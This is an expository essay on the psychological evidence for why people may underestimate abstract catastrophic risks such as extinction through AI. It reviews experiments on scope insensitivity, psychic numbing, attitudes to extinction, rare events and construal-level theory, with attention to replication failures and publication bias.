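# Why people may underestimate abstract catastrophic risks and over-trust authority: the psychological evidence and its bearing on AI risk

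## The three claims and what would count as a bias

An abstract catastrophic risk is a danger of very large harm that has no identified victims and no past occurrences from which to estimate its probability. Human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is one example. River floods don't qualify because hydrologists can count past floods and the people living on the flood plain can be named. The overlapping term existential risk covers dangers of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. People who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously often find the public and political response weak, and many explain it with psychology. Their explanations mostly make one of three claims: that people neglect abstract dangers, trust authority too much, or reason away beliefs that would be uncomfortable to act on.

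A test of the neglect claim needs two dangers with the same stated probability and death toll, one described through a past event and named victims and the other through numbers alone. If the claim is right, people will worry less about the abstract danger and pay less to prevent it. One proposed mechanism is scope insensitivity, in which concern grows much more slowly than the number of lives at stake.

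The over-trust claim is about authority bias, which is giving an authority's orders or statements more weight than its reliability warrants. This includes obedience (doing what an authority orders, whether or not one thinks it is right) and epistemic deference (believing something because a source one regards as expert or official believes it). A test has to fix or measure how reliable the authority is, because following a reliable adviser is not an error. Authority bias will lower concern about AI when people over-trust officials who reassure them, and raise it when they over-trust laboratory heads who warn them.

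The self-justification claim usually rests on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort said to arise from holding inconsistent beliefs or acting against a belief. This discomfort would lead to motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they welcome its conclusion. To test the claim, researchers can keep the evidence the same and give people more to lose by accepting the conclusion. If the claim is right, belief should fall. This is hard to arrange outside the laboratory. If engineers at AI companies rate the risk lower than equally informed engineers elsewhere, their salaries may have shaped their beliefs, or people who already thought the risk was low may have taken the jobs.

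### Two meanings of "underestimate"

A person can underestimate a risk by giving it too low a probability, or by doing too little about it given the probability she accepts. If the evidence supports a one in twenty chance of an AI catastrophe, putting the chance at one in a thousand is an error of belief. Someone who accepts the one in twenty figure but never thinks about it again may have made an error of response.

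Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether people underestimate a risk or accept the odds and still don't act. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) cites the finding that people refuse flood insurance even when subsidies bring the price far below its fair value. They may think a flood is very unlikely, or they may accept the odds and still not buy, and the sales figures would be the same in both cases.

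An error of response is the harder of the two to prove. A 1% chance that 8 billion people die comes to 80 million expected deaths, more than the 60 million that Yudkowsky gives for the Second World War. But this arithmetic leaves out how much one person's time or money would help, and someone who does nothing may see nothing useful to do. A fair test would compare how the same person treats two dangers of equal stated probability and equal harm, with remedies that take about the same time and money and achieve about as much. Survey researchers more often measure issue priority, meaning how high people rank a problem among others, and a person can give a danger a high probability and still rank it low.

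### Three standards for calling a judgement biased

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a standard, so anyone who claims to have found one must state the standard. The simplest standard is a known correct answer. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. Participants judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, but disease killed about 16 times as many. The same standard applies to confidence. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of a quantity. Of 1,000 true values, 426 fell outside the ranges, compared with about 20 if people had been well calibrated.

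Consistency between a person's judgements is a standard we can apply without knowing any facts about the world. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 88 undergraduates read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism, and 89% of them ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the ranking is wrong whoever Linda is. But an inconsistency shows only that some judgement is wrong, not which one. Eric Johnson and colleagues asked groups of business students what they would pay for terrorism insurance on a study trip to Bangkok. The average was $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for the flights both ways and $7.44 for the entire trip. These prices are inconsistent because the broader policies include the narrower ones, but they don't show whether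 the students overvalued the narrow cover or undervalued the broad cover.

A researcher can also compare people with better-informed judges. Ruscio and Gera (2013), in *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator*, describe a telephone survey of 4,835 American adults. Zeljka Buturovic and Daniel Klein marked answers to eight of its economic questions as "unenlightened" if they departed from the consensus among economists, for example by disagreeing that rent control leads to housing shortages. After Ruscio and Gera reversed the scale so that a high score meant agreement with economists, Republicans averaged 6.39 and Democrats 3.41. The choice of questions could explain a gap that wide as easily as a difference in knowledge could. Informed judges can also be badly wrong. Yudkowsky cites a study of 1,531 patients with coughs. Among the patients to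 whom physicians gave the highest chance of pneumonia (88% on average), fewer than 20% had it.

We have no known correct answer for the probability of extinction through AI, because it has never happened and past cases can't supply a rate. Yudkowsky notes that the Toba supereruption of about 73,000 BCE may have come close to ending the species, but a volcanic eruption doesn't provide a base rate for extinction through AI. If extinction occurs, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If a decade passes safely, that won't refute a forecast of either 1% or 10%, because an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times in ten. With pneumonia, researchers can pool many forecasts and check whether the events that physicians rated at 10% happened a tenth of the time, but they can't do this for human extinction. They can test a person's calibration on other questions, but must then assume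 that the skill carries over.

That leaves checking whether people's judgments are consistent and comparing them with those of informed judges. AI researchers are the obvious candidates, though many have a stake in the answer and none has a track record of predicting extinction.

### Yudkowsky's chapter on global risks

The heuristics-and-biases programme in cognitive psychology studies reproducible errors of reasoning. A heuristic is a quick way of thinking that gives good approximate answers in many cases, and biases are the systematic errors it produces in the others. Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* applied the programme to disasters on the largest scale.

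Several of the biases Yudkowsky lists would push estimates of extinction risk down. People judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind (availability), and residents of flood plains seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Yudkowsky tentatively inferred from this that people may underestimate extinction risk because humanity has never gone extinct. Hindsight bias makes past disasters look predictable, so people expect too few surprises. He connects this with "Black Swans", Nassim Taleb's term for rare and enormous events that fall outside anyone's model. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will occur. Seven independent events, each with a 10% chance, have about a 52% chance of at least one happening, and extinction could likewise happen in many ways.

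Others on the list, such as scope neglect (his name for scope insensitivity) and bystander apathy, concern how people respond more than what they believe. In Bibb Latané and John Darley's experiments, 75% of people alone in a room left to report smoke coming under the door, compared with 10% of those who sat with two confederates who ignored it.

But many of the biases on the list would raise estimates of risk, or could move them either way. The Linda experiment illustrates the conjunction fallacy, in which added detail makes a story seem more probable even though it makes the story less probable. A detailed account of an AI takeover benefits from this as much as a detailed reassurance does. In anchoring, an irrelevant number or image pulls a judgement towards itself, and Yudkowsky complains of journalists who cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. The affect heuristic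 leads people to judge both the benefits and the risks of a technology by their general feeling about it, so enthusiasts will see too little danger and opponents too much. Overconfidence and confirmation bias (looking for evidence that fits what one already thinks) affect everyone. Even Lichtenstein's study, Yudkowsky's main evidence on availability, found that people overestimate rare causes of death. So the list by itself does not predict that people underestimate AI risk. The claim that they do depends heavily on the analogy with floods, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that no experimental literature specific to existential risks yet existed.

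He also assured readers that researchers had already tested the obvious objections and found the results "robust". He wrote this in his draft of August 2006, before psychologists began repeating one another's experiments on a large scale.

### Why a belief's cause does not settle its truth

Yudkowsky's chapter repeatedly warns that a person who learns a list of biases, and then looks for them only in opponents, will change her mind more slowly than if she had never read the list. He draws this from a study in which Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and politically knowledgeable students did this more because they knew more counterarguments. Yudkowsky says he avoids discussing the research on overconfidence with anyone who has not heard this warning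 first.

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. A belief's origin matters only to how much weight the believer's word deserves as evidence. Suppose a psychologist proved that an AI executive dismisses extinction risk because his fortune depends on dismissing it. His listeners should then give his word less weight, but they should not raise their estimate of the risk above what the remaining evidence supports, because he would call the risk small whether it was small or large. The same reasoning applies to a safety researcher whose funding and friendships depend on the risk being serious.

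Any explanation of why people underestimate AI risk assumes that they do. Yudkowsky advises beginning with an opponent's factual mistakes: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" He says that finding the yearly probability of an asteroid strike requires studying astronomy and the historical record. Estimating AI risk likewise requires technical work, which findings about human judgement cannot replace.

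### How to read the experiments

Psychologists report the strength of a result as an effect size. The most common, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread within a group. *CL*, a teaching note (Wuensch, 2015), explains Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong's method for converting d into the probability that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one. If both groups follow a normal curve with equal spread, the gap between two randomly drawn scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of a single score. Dividing d by √2 and looking up the result on the normal curve therefore gives the probability. For example, American men and women differ in height by d = 2.00, which gives 2.00/√2 = 1.41 and a 92% chance that a random man is taller than a random woman.

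In 1998, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope tested whether people think more abstractly about the distant future and found d = 0.92. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the test with 2,941 people and found d = 0.08. Dividing 0.92 by √2 gives 0.65, which corresponds to about a 74% chance that a random person thinking about the distant future thinks more abstractly than a random person thinking about the near future. At d = 0.08, the chance is about 52%. An effect that small might still matter when summed over millions of voters, but it could not explain why a typical person ignores a danger.

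Estimates can shrink this much because of publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish results that support the hypothesis and leave out those that don't. This also inflates the effects that are published. With 20 people in each group, a result is statistically significant at the usual threshold only if the observed d is about 0.64 or more. If the true effect is 0.08, any study published because it found a significant effect will overstate it at least eightfold.

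A registered report removes the incentive because the journal reviews the question and methods before anyone collects data, and commits to publishing whatever the results are. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared the first hypothesis in 152 ordinary psychology papers with the first in 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of that gap may come from researchers choosing registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, but Scheel and colleagues consider reduced bias a plausible factor.

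In a multilab replication, many laboratories run the same protocol and pool their data, which gives a precise estimate. The study by Calderon and colleagues was both a multilab replication and a registered report, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions across its four experiments. A meta-analysis, the older way of combining evidence, is a statistical average of existing studies, so any bias in those studies also affects the average. In *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, Kvarven compared 15 meta-analyses with multilab replications on the same topics and found that the effect sizes differed significantly.

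Across 68 effects from 13 multilab projects, Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020) found only limited variation in results when laboratories differed in minor ways (*Heterogeneity in Direct Replications in Psychology and Its Association With Effect Size*). This gives some reason to doubt an explanation that defenders of an original finding often offer for a failed replication, that the new participants or settings were different, although that explanation can be correct.

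*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the usual test of significance, 49% of the papers replicated. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which for two equal groups is roughly a fall in d from 0.5 to 0.2. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 ways of scoring success, and a replication can fail because of poor design or bad luck. The sample begins in 2009, so it does not include the older experiments in Yudkowsky's chapter.

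## Experiments on large death tolls and rare events

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Exxon faced claims for the loss of wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists price such losses by contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state what they would pay for something that is not bought or sold. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to test the method, and one of the team's experiments became a standard example of scope insensitivity.

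Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers at malls in Atlanta what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in waste-oil ponds. Some shoppers read that the programme would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median offer was $25 in all three groups. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

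Carson (1997) replied in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that flat answers come from poor surveys and that researchers can generally avoid them. The bird questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. A shopper who cared about the population as a whole rather than each bird had little reason to pay much more for the largest programme. A few very large offers also made the averages imprecise. Using the team's own figures with the extreme answers trimmed, Carson found that offers rose with the share of birds saved, though not at every step. He conceded that anyone who trusts a quick shopping-mall survey should count the study as evidence of insensitivity.

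David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The three groups' average offers were $84, $62 and $122. Without the two largest offers, the averages were $54, $62 and $88. With only about 30 people in each group, two answers could determine whether more birds seemed to be worth more money. Carson counted over 30 other tests that offered different amounts of a good to separate groups. Two large surveys from 1994, conducted in person with extensive visual aids, found strong evidence against the idea that people ignore scope. Both sides had a stake in the argument. Exxon paid for the bird study, and Carson helped lead the survey that the State of Alaska used to value the damage from the spill.

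A survey passes a scope test if people offer significantly more for more of the good, even if the increase isn't proportionate. Daniel Kahneman claimed in the 1980s that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in Muskoka, a small part of the province. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and put the difference at 50%. That is enough to pass a scope test, but it is small if the larger programme covers many times as many lakes. Carson pointed out that economists can predict only the direction of the difference, because a person may reasonably care less about the hundredth lake than about the first. Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train argued in 2012 that a survey should also have to show an adequate increase, and Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) disputed their case in *On the adequacy of scope test results*.

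Good surveys can make people notice scope, but we have much less evidence that people respond in proportion to it. Each shopper in Atlanta also saw only one number, with nothing to show whether 2,000 birds was a lot. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the study with Desvousges and colleagues, noted in a later foreword to it that buyers in a market can compare the alternatives before they choose. People who read that AI might kill everyone, like the shoppers, have nothing to compare it with unless somebody gives them a second danger.

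### Psychic numbing

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, attributes scope insensitivity to psychic numbing, in which people feel less per victim as the number of victims grows. He argues that people value lives largely by how they feel about them, and that they feel strongly about a person they can picture but cannot picture 200,000 people.

The mildest form of numbing is a concave value function, in which each additional death adds less concern than the one before. Suppose concern equals the square root of the number of deaths, N^0.5. One death then produces 1 unit of concern, 100 deaths produce 10 and 10,000 produce 100. Each of the 10,000 victims gets a hundredth of the concern that a single victim gets, and a disaster has to kill four times as many people to cause twice the concern. In the bird survey, the amounts people offered rose far more slowly. If 2,000 birds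 are worth $80, a square-root rule makes 200,000 worth $800. Shoppers offered $88, which implies an exponent of about 0.02.

Slovic and others have also proposed that compassion can collapse, so that total concern falls as the number of victims rises, perhaps from the second victim onwards. This claim is much stronger because it implies that people can do less about a larger disaster than about a smaller one, whereas with a concave function they still do more.

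In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) looked for both patterns in brain scans of 25 people living in Britain. The participants read 200 brief headlines about real people in danger, in Britain or 56 other countries, and then learned whether those people had lived or died. In another 100 trials, mixed in with the headlines, the participants risked losing credits, each of which was an entry in a lottery for £50. Activity in visual areas and part of the prefrontal cortex rose with the number of credits at risk. No brain region responded more strongly when more British lives were at risk, and many regions responded less. For people abroad, activity in the visual cortex rose with the number at risk, but activity in several other regions was low for one person, higher for groups of 2 to 500, and low again for larger groups.

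This looks like a collapse of compassion, but the evidence is weak. The sample was small (25 people), and the researchers tested for the rise and fall in responses to foreign lives only after seeing it in their plots. Losing one's own lottery entries also differs in several ways from reading about strangers in danger. And the pattern reversed when participants learned the outcome. In three brain regions linked to feeling other people's pain, the gap between the response to deaths and the weaker response to survivals grew with the number of victims.

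The same people also imagined being a government minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of several flood projects. On average they gave £13,175 to save one British life, about £14,900 to save five and about £76,000 to save 10,812. The amount per life fell from £13,175 to £7, but the total kept rising, as it would with a concave function. The £100,000 limit partly explains why spending rose so slowly at the largest numbers of lives. It can't explain why people gave only 13% more to save five lives than to save one, because hardly anyone reached the limit when five lives were at stake.

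Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Vargas, Maier and colleagues (2021), in *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping*, counted negative words in about 120 million English tweets on the pandemic. These words became rarer in late 2020 while American deaths climbed steeply, and the researchers suggested numbing as the reason. But they attributed the longer decline mainly to vaccination, and their list of negative words included neutral ones such as "feel" and "mood".

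### The identifiable victim

Charities have long relied on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to a specific person than to unnamed people. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic tested this in 2007 by paying people $5 to fill in a survey and then inviting them to donate some of the money to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, compared with $1.14 for those who read statistics about millions of hungry people and $1.43 for those who read both.

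Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 people and a plan registered in advance. They found that naming a victim had no effect on donations. The donations were hypothetical, so an effect might still appear with real money, but they also reanalysed an earlier meta-analysis and found signs of publication bias. Their participants did show scope insensitivity, giving about as much to one child as to millions of people.

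Vivid descriptions may make people less sensitive to numbers. *Frozen by stress* (Li, Liu and Li, 2019) describes an experiment in which Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people to donate to save pandas. People offered about the same for four pandas as for one when the presentation stirred feeling, but significantly more for four when plain dots stood for the pandas. If this result holds up, campaigners who replace statistics about AI risk with the story of one victim may raise concern without making it more proportionate to the size of the danger.

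### Extinction and near-extinction

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was greater than the difference between peace and 99%, because the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and humanity might still have a long future. He predicted that most people would disagree with him.

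Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested the prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. The 257 British participants in the basic version first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80% of people dead and everyone dead. As expected, 213 ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those 213 whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and everyone dead. Only 50 (23%) chose the second difference, the answer that treats extinction as uniquely bad.

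Other participants received altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it sterilized people but killed nobody. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing them all. In a fourth, unless everyone died, humanity would go on for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage in each group who judged extinction uniquely bad.

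| Participants | Basic version | Zebras | No more children | Long-term reminder | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the lost future. The results for the reminder fit this best, although the instruction to "remember to consider" the long term was in bold type, and some participants may have given the answer they thought was wanted. The evidence about immediate deaths is weaker, since among Americans the results for the version without killing did not differ significantly from those for the basic one. The zebra version changed more than the amount of suffering, because many people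 value zebras more as a species than as individuals.

We can't tell from the answers whether psychic numbing was at work. If concern grows with the square root of the number of deaths, then in a world of 8 billion people the first 6.4 billion deaths produce 80,000 units of concern and the remaining 1.6 billion add only about 9,400. But someone who gives every death equal weight also finds the first 80% worse, four times as bad as the last 20%. A person would find the last 20% worse only if they counted something besides the deaths.

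Whether it is a mistake to leave out the value of future lives depends on moral philosophy. Parfit held that it is good for happy people to come into existence, so extinction destroys an enormous amount of value. Others hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that people who are never born are not harmed. In the first study by Schubert and colleagues, 183 Americans rated whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and their average was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral. Someone with no firm view on that question can consistently judge the deaths of the first 80% of people to be worse than the deaths of the last 20%.

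The best argument for calling the answer an error is that it changes so easily. In his summary, also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) called people's views on the question relatively unstable and suggested that most people have hardly thought about it. A judgement that a one-paragraph reminder can shift is probably not a considered one. Yet after reading the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans still thought the first 80% was worse. The description of a very good future changed more minds, but it also gave people new facts, and changing an answer because of new facts doesn't mean the old one was biased. The informed views of people who work on existential risk can't settle the matter either, since many of them probably chose the work because they already found extinction uniquely bad.

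The disagreement also matters less for policy than it may seem, because the deaths of 8 billion people are a reason to prevent a catastrophe on either view. People who give the danger little priority must also be discounting those deaths, or doubting that anyone can prevent them.

### Raising the stakes without raising the priority

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, tried to raise the priority people give to preventing extinction. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half of the participants first answered the same question about a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million, a comparison meant to make clear that extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people. Answering the city question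 first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

Participants then chose between spending limited resources on reducing extinction risk and spending them on healthcare, education, law and order, transport or homelessness. On a scale from −3 to +3, where +3 meant strongly favouring spending on extinction risk, the two groups averaged 0.54 and 0.64, not a significant difference. People accepted a lower threshold for making extinction the top priority, but their spending priorities barely changed.

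In a further experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Most of them could do it afterwards, but the trained group gave extinction no more priority than untrained participants did. The trained group's median estimate of the likelihood of extinction was also lower, at 5% compared with 12%.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed and may not come from this kind of calculation. Alternatively, participants may have doubted that the money would do much. Two thirds leaned towards agreeing that society could meaningfully reduce the risk this century, but the researchers did not ask how much they thought a given sum would achieve. Someone who knows what a new hospital does, but has no idea what an extinction-prevention programme would do, might choose the hospital without neglecting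 the risk of extinction.

### Rare events in memory and experience

In the experiments described so far, participants knew how many lives were at stake, but for most dangers people must also judge how likely the harm is. They often rely on availability, or how easily they can think of examples. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Kahneman read people lists of names, some with 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others with the sexes reversed. Of the 99 people asked whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

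Schubert and colleagues cite Jonathan Wiener, who argued, much as Yudkowsky did, that people who rely on availability, judging risks by how easily examples come to mind, will neglect new kinds of risk and major catastrophes. But films and novels also supply examples. Many people can picture an AI takeover even though nobody remembers one, and we can't tell from availability alone whether the fiction or the lack of memories affects their judgment more.

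People more clearly neglect rare events when they learn about them from experience. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared two ways of learning about a gamble. Half of their 100 participants read the odds. The other half pressed two buttons as often as they liked and watched the outcomes before making a choice that counted. In one problem, they could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of those who had read the odds, but only 28% of those who had learned by pressing buttons.

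Most of this description-experience gap comes from small samples. The typical participant pressed the buttons about 15 times, or roughly seven times per button. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance (0.9^7) of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. In 2018 Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 such choices by over 6,000 people. They found that the gap was robust, that small samples were its largest cause, and that a smaller gap remained when people had seen representative samples.

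Real dangers give people even less evidence. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of 30 years without one is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so most people who live with the danger that long will not see it happen. Those quiet years should reassure them very little. If the true chance were only 0.1% a year, the probability of 30 quiet years would be about 97%, so the experience favours the lower figure by only 1.3 to 1. Extinction poses a further problem, because anyone who looks back on the record must have survived, whatever the risk was.

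### Biases that inflate small risks

People who read a small probability often treat it as larger than it is. In the prospect theory of Kahneman and Tversky, people choose as if they had replaced each probability p with a decision weight w(p). Their 1992 version of the formula is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

where γ sets how strongly the weights depart from the stated probabilities. They put γ at 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance, p^γ is 0.0417 and (1 − p)^γ is 0.9931. These add up to 1.0348, and raising that to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.0508. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives a weight of about 0.040, so a person with this curve treats a 1% chance of loss much as if it were 4%. At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability.

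Kahneman and Tversky estimated γ from the choices of 25 graduate students, so the exact number is not very reliable. The broader pattern has better support. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the original 1979 questions on prospect theory with about 4,000 people in 19 countries and replicated nearly all of the results, though some were weaker. A decision weight describes how much a probability affects a choice, which can differ from the probability a person believes. Someone can believe that a loss has a 1% chance and still pay as much to avoid it as if the chance were 4%.

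Some dangers worry people more than their death tolls would suggest. In a 1987 review, Slovic described studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how controllable, familiar and deadly they were. The ratings fell along two main dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and the more they dread a hazard, the more strictly they want governments to regulate it. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. Extinction through AI would be uncontrollable, fatal and new, so if the same pattern holds, people who think about it will worry a great deal.

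Strong feelings can also lead people to ignore the odds, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. In 2001 Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid either a painful electric shock or the loss of $20. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10, so a 99-fold rise in probability raised the payment by less than half. This evidence is uncertain, though, because the Many Labs 2 project repeated another experiment from the same paper, which compared a kiss from a film star with cash, and found almost none of the original effect.

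A detailed story can raise people's probability estimates. In the early 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America within a year that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together, the same conjunction fallacy as in the Linda experiment. Professional forecasters also made this error when they gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland causing a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union than to a break with no cause given.

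A detailed account of an AI takeover can gain credibility in the same way. The general claim that AI could somehow cause extinction covers every such account, so it must be at least as likely as any one of them, but it may convince fewer people.

### What decides the direction

People tend to give a rare event too little weight when they rely on their own experience, in which it has usually not happened, and too much weight when they have just read a number or a story about it. Even people who learn of the same small probability in the same way can react very differently. Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey sold people insurance against unlikely losses in a laboratory auction. When the chance of a loss was about 1%, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the insurance was worth. This split may help to explain why many people refuse flood insurance. Kahneman and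 Tversky had warned in 1979 that people either ignore very unlikely events or overweight them, and that their theory could not predict which.

Nobody has experienced extinction through AI, so people can learn about it only from descriptions, which should raise their estimates. The available estimates of extinction from any cause fit this prediction. Coleman and colleagues found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median in a Chinese sample was 15%. The median in a separate survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk was 6%. We don't know the true figure, and the wording of the question has a large effect. In an earlier study that asked when humanity would go extinct, only 3% chose a time within the next 100 years. Still, people asked directly for a probability don't seem to give lower figures than specialists do.

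They are reluctant to act on those figures, however. The median American in the same survey said that extinction would have to be 30% likely before preventing it became the highest priority. In another sample, people ranked it sixth out of eight issues, behind law and order and ahead of transport and car crashes. But people answer these surveys just after someone has described the danger to them. On an ordinary day nobody describes it, and they may go back to relying on their own experience, in which the catastrophe has never happened.

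## Experiments on distance and abstraction

The gap between people's estimates of extinction risk and the priority they give it may also arise because the catastrophe feels far away. Psychological distance is how far away something seems in time, space, social relation or likelihood. The usual argument is that people think about distant things abstractly, that abstract thoughts stir little emotion, and that people do little when they feel little emotion. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one of them could be false while the others are true.

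### Construal-level theory

The claim that distance makes people think abstractly comes from construal-level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman have developed since 1998. A construal is a mental picture of something. A low-level construal of a dessert might be a homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust, while a high-level construal is just "a dessert". Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, explain why distance might have this effect. A request to "play a CD" works only where people have CDs, but "play some music" makes sense almost anywhere. General ideas hold up better across times and places, so people can be expected to rely on them more when they think about next year, another continent, a stranger or an unlikely event.

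In the 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to choose between a description of how an activity is done and a description of why, for each of 19 activities from a questionnaire called the Behavior Identification Form. "Locking a door", for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Some participants imagined doing the activities tomorrow and others next year. Those who imagined next year chose more "why" descriptions (d = 0.92), though the sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.18 to 1.66. In 2006, Kentaro Fujita and colleagues found a similar effect of physical distance (d = 0.55) when they asked 68 students in New York to imagine moving to a flat 3 miles or 3,000 miles away.

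Soderberg and colleagues combined 125 studies that measured abstraction directly and found an average effect of 0.475. Independent laboratories reported effects as large as those from researchers connected with Trope and Liberman. To check for publication bias, Soderberg and colleagues used trim and fill, which estimates how many small results are missing from a lopsided set of studies and adds them. This added 39 hypothetical studies and lowered the average to 0.299. The researchers remained confident in the effect, partly because imprecise measures would have made it look smaller than it was.

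But the median experiment of this kind had only 70 participants and needed an observed d of about 0.48 to reach significance, so publication bias alone could have produced an average as high as 0.475. In 2024 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a newer correction for publication bias and put the average near zero. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this correction can pull real effects towards zero. The same blog is also critical of the theory, and published Schimmack (2022), *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*.

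### The replications

The new data that Calderon and colleagues published in April 2026 matter much more than statistical corrections, which can't settle how large an effect is when the underlying studies are this small. Their 78 laboratories repeated the experiments on time and space. They found no suitable original experiments on social distance or likelihood, so they designed two new ones in the same way. In one, participants imagined the activities being done by a person like themselves or quite unlike them. In the other, they imagined helping a friend who would move house only if he got a job, which he had either a 95% or a 5% chance of getting.

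| Type of distance | Near and far versions | Average number of abstract choices, near | Average number of abstract choices, far | d | Original d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow, next year | 9.09 of 19 | 9.41 of 19 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Space | Home city, distant city | 8.31 of 13 | 8.41 of 13 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Likelihood | 95% chance, 5% chance | 4.53 of 9 | 4.62 of 9 | 0.03 | – |
| Social | Similar person, dissimilar person | 10.60 of 25 | 9.28 of 25 | −0.27 | – |

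The effects of space and likelihood are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect of time is barely significant and comes from only five of the 19 activities, while another five showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. A researcher would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

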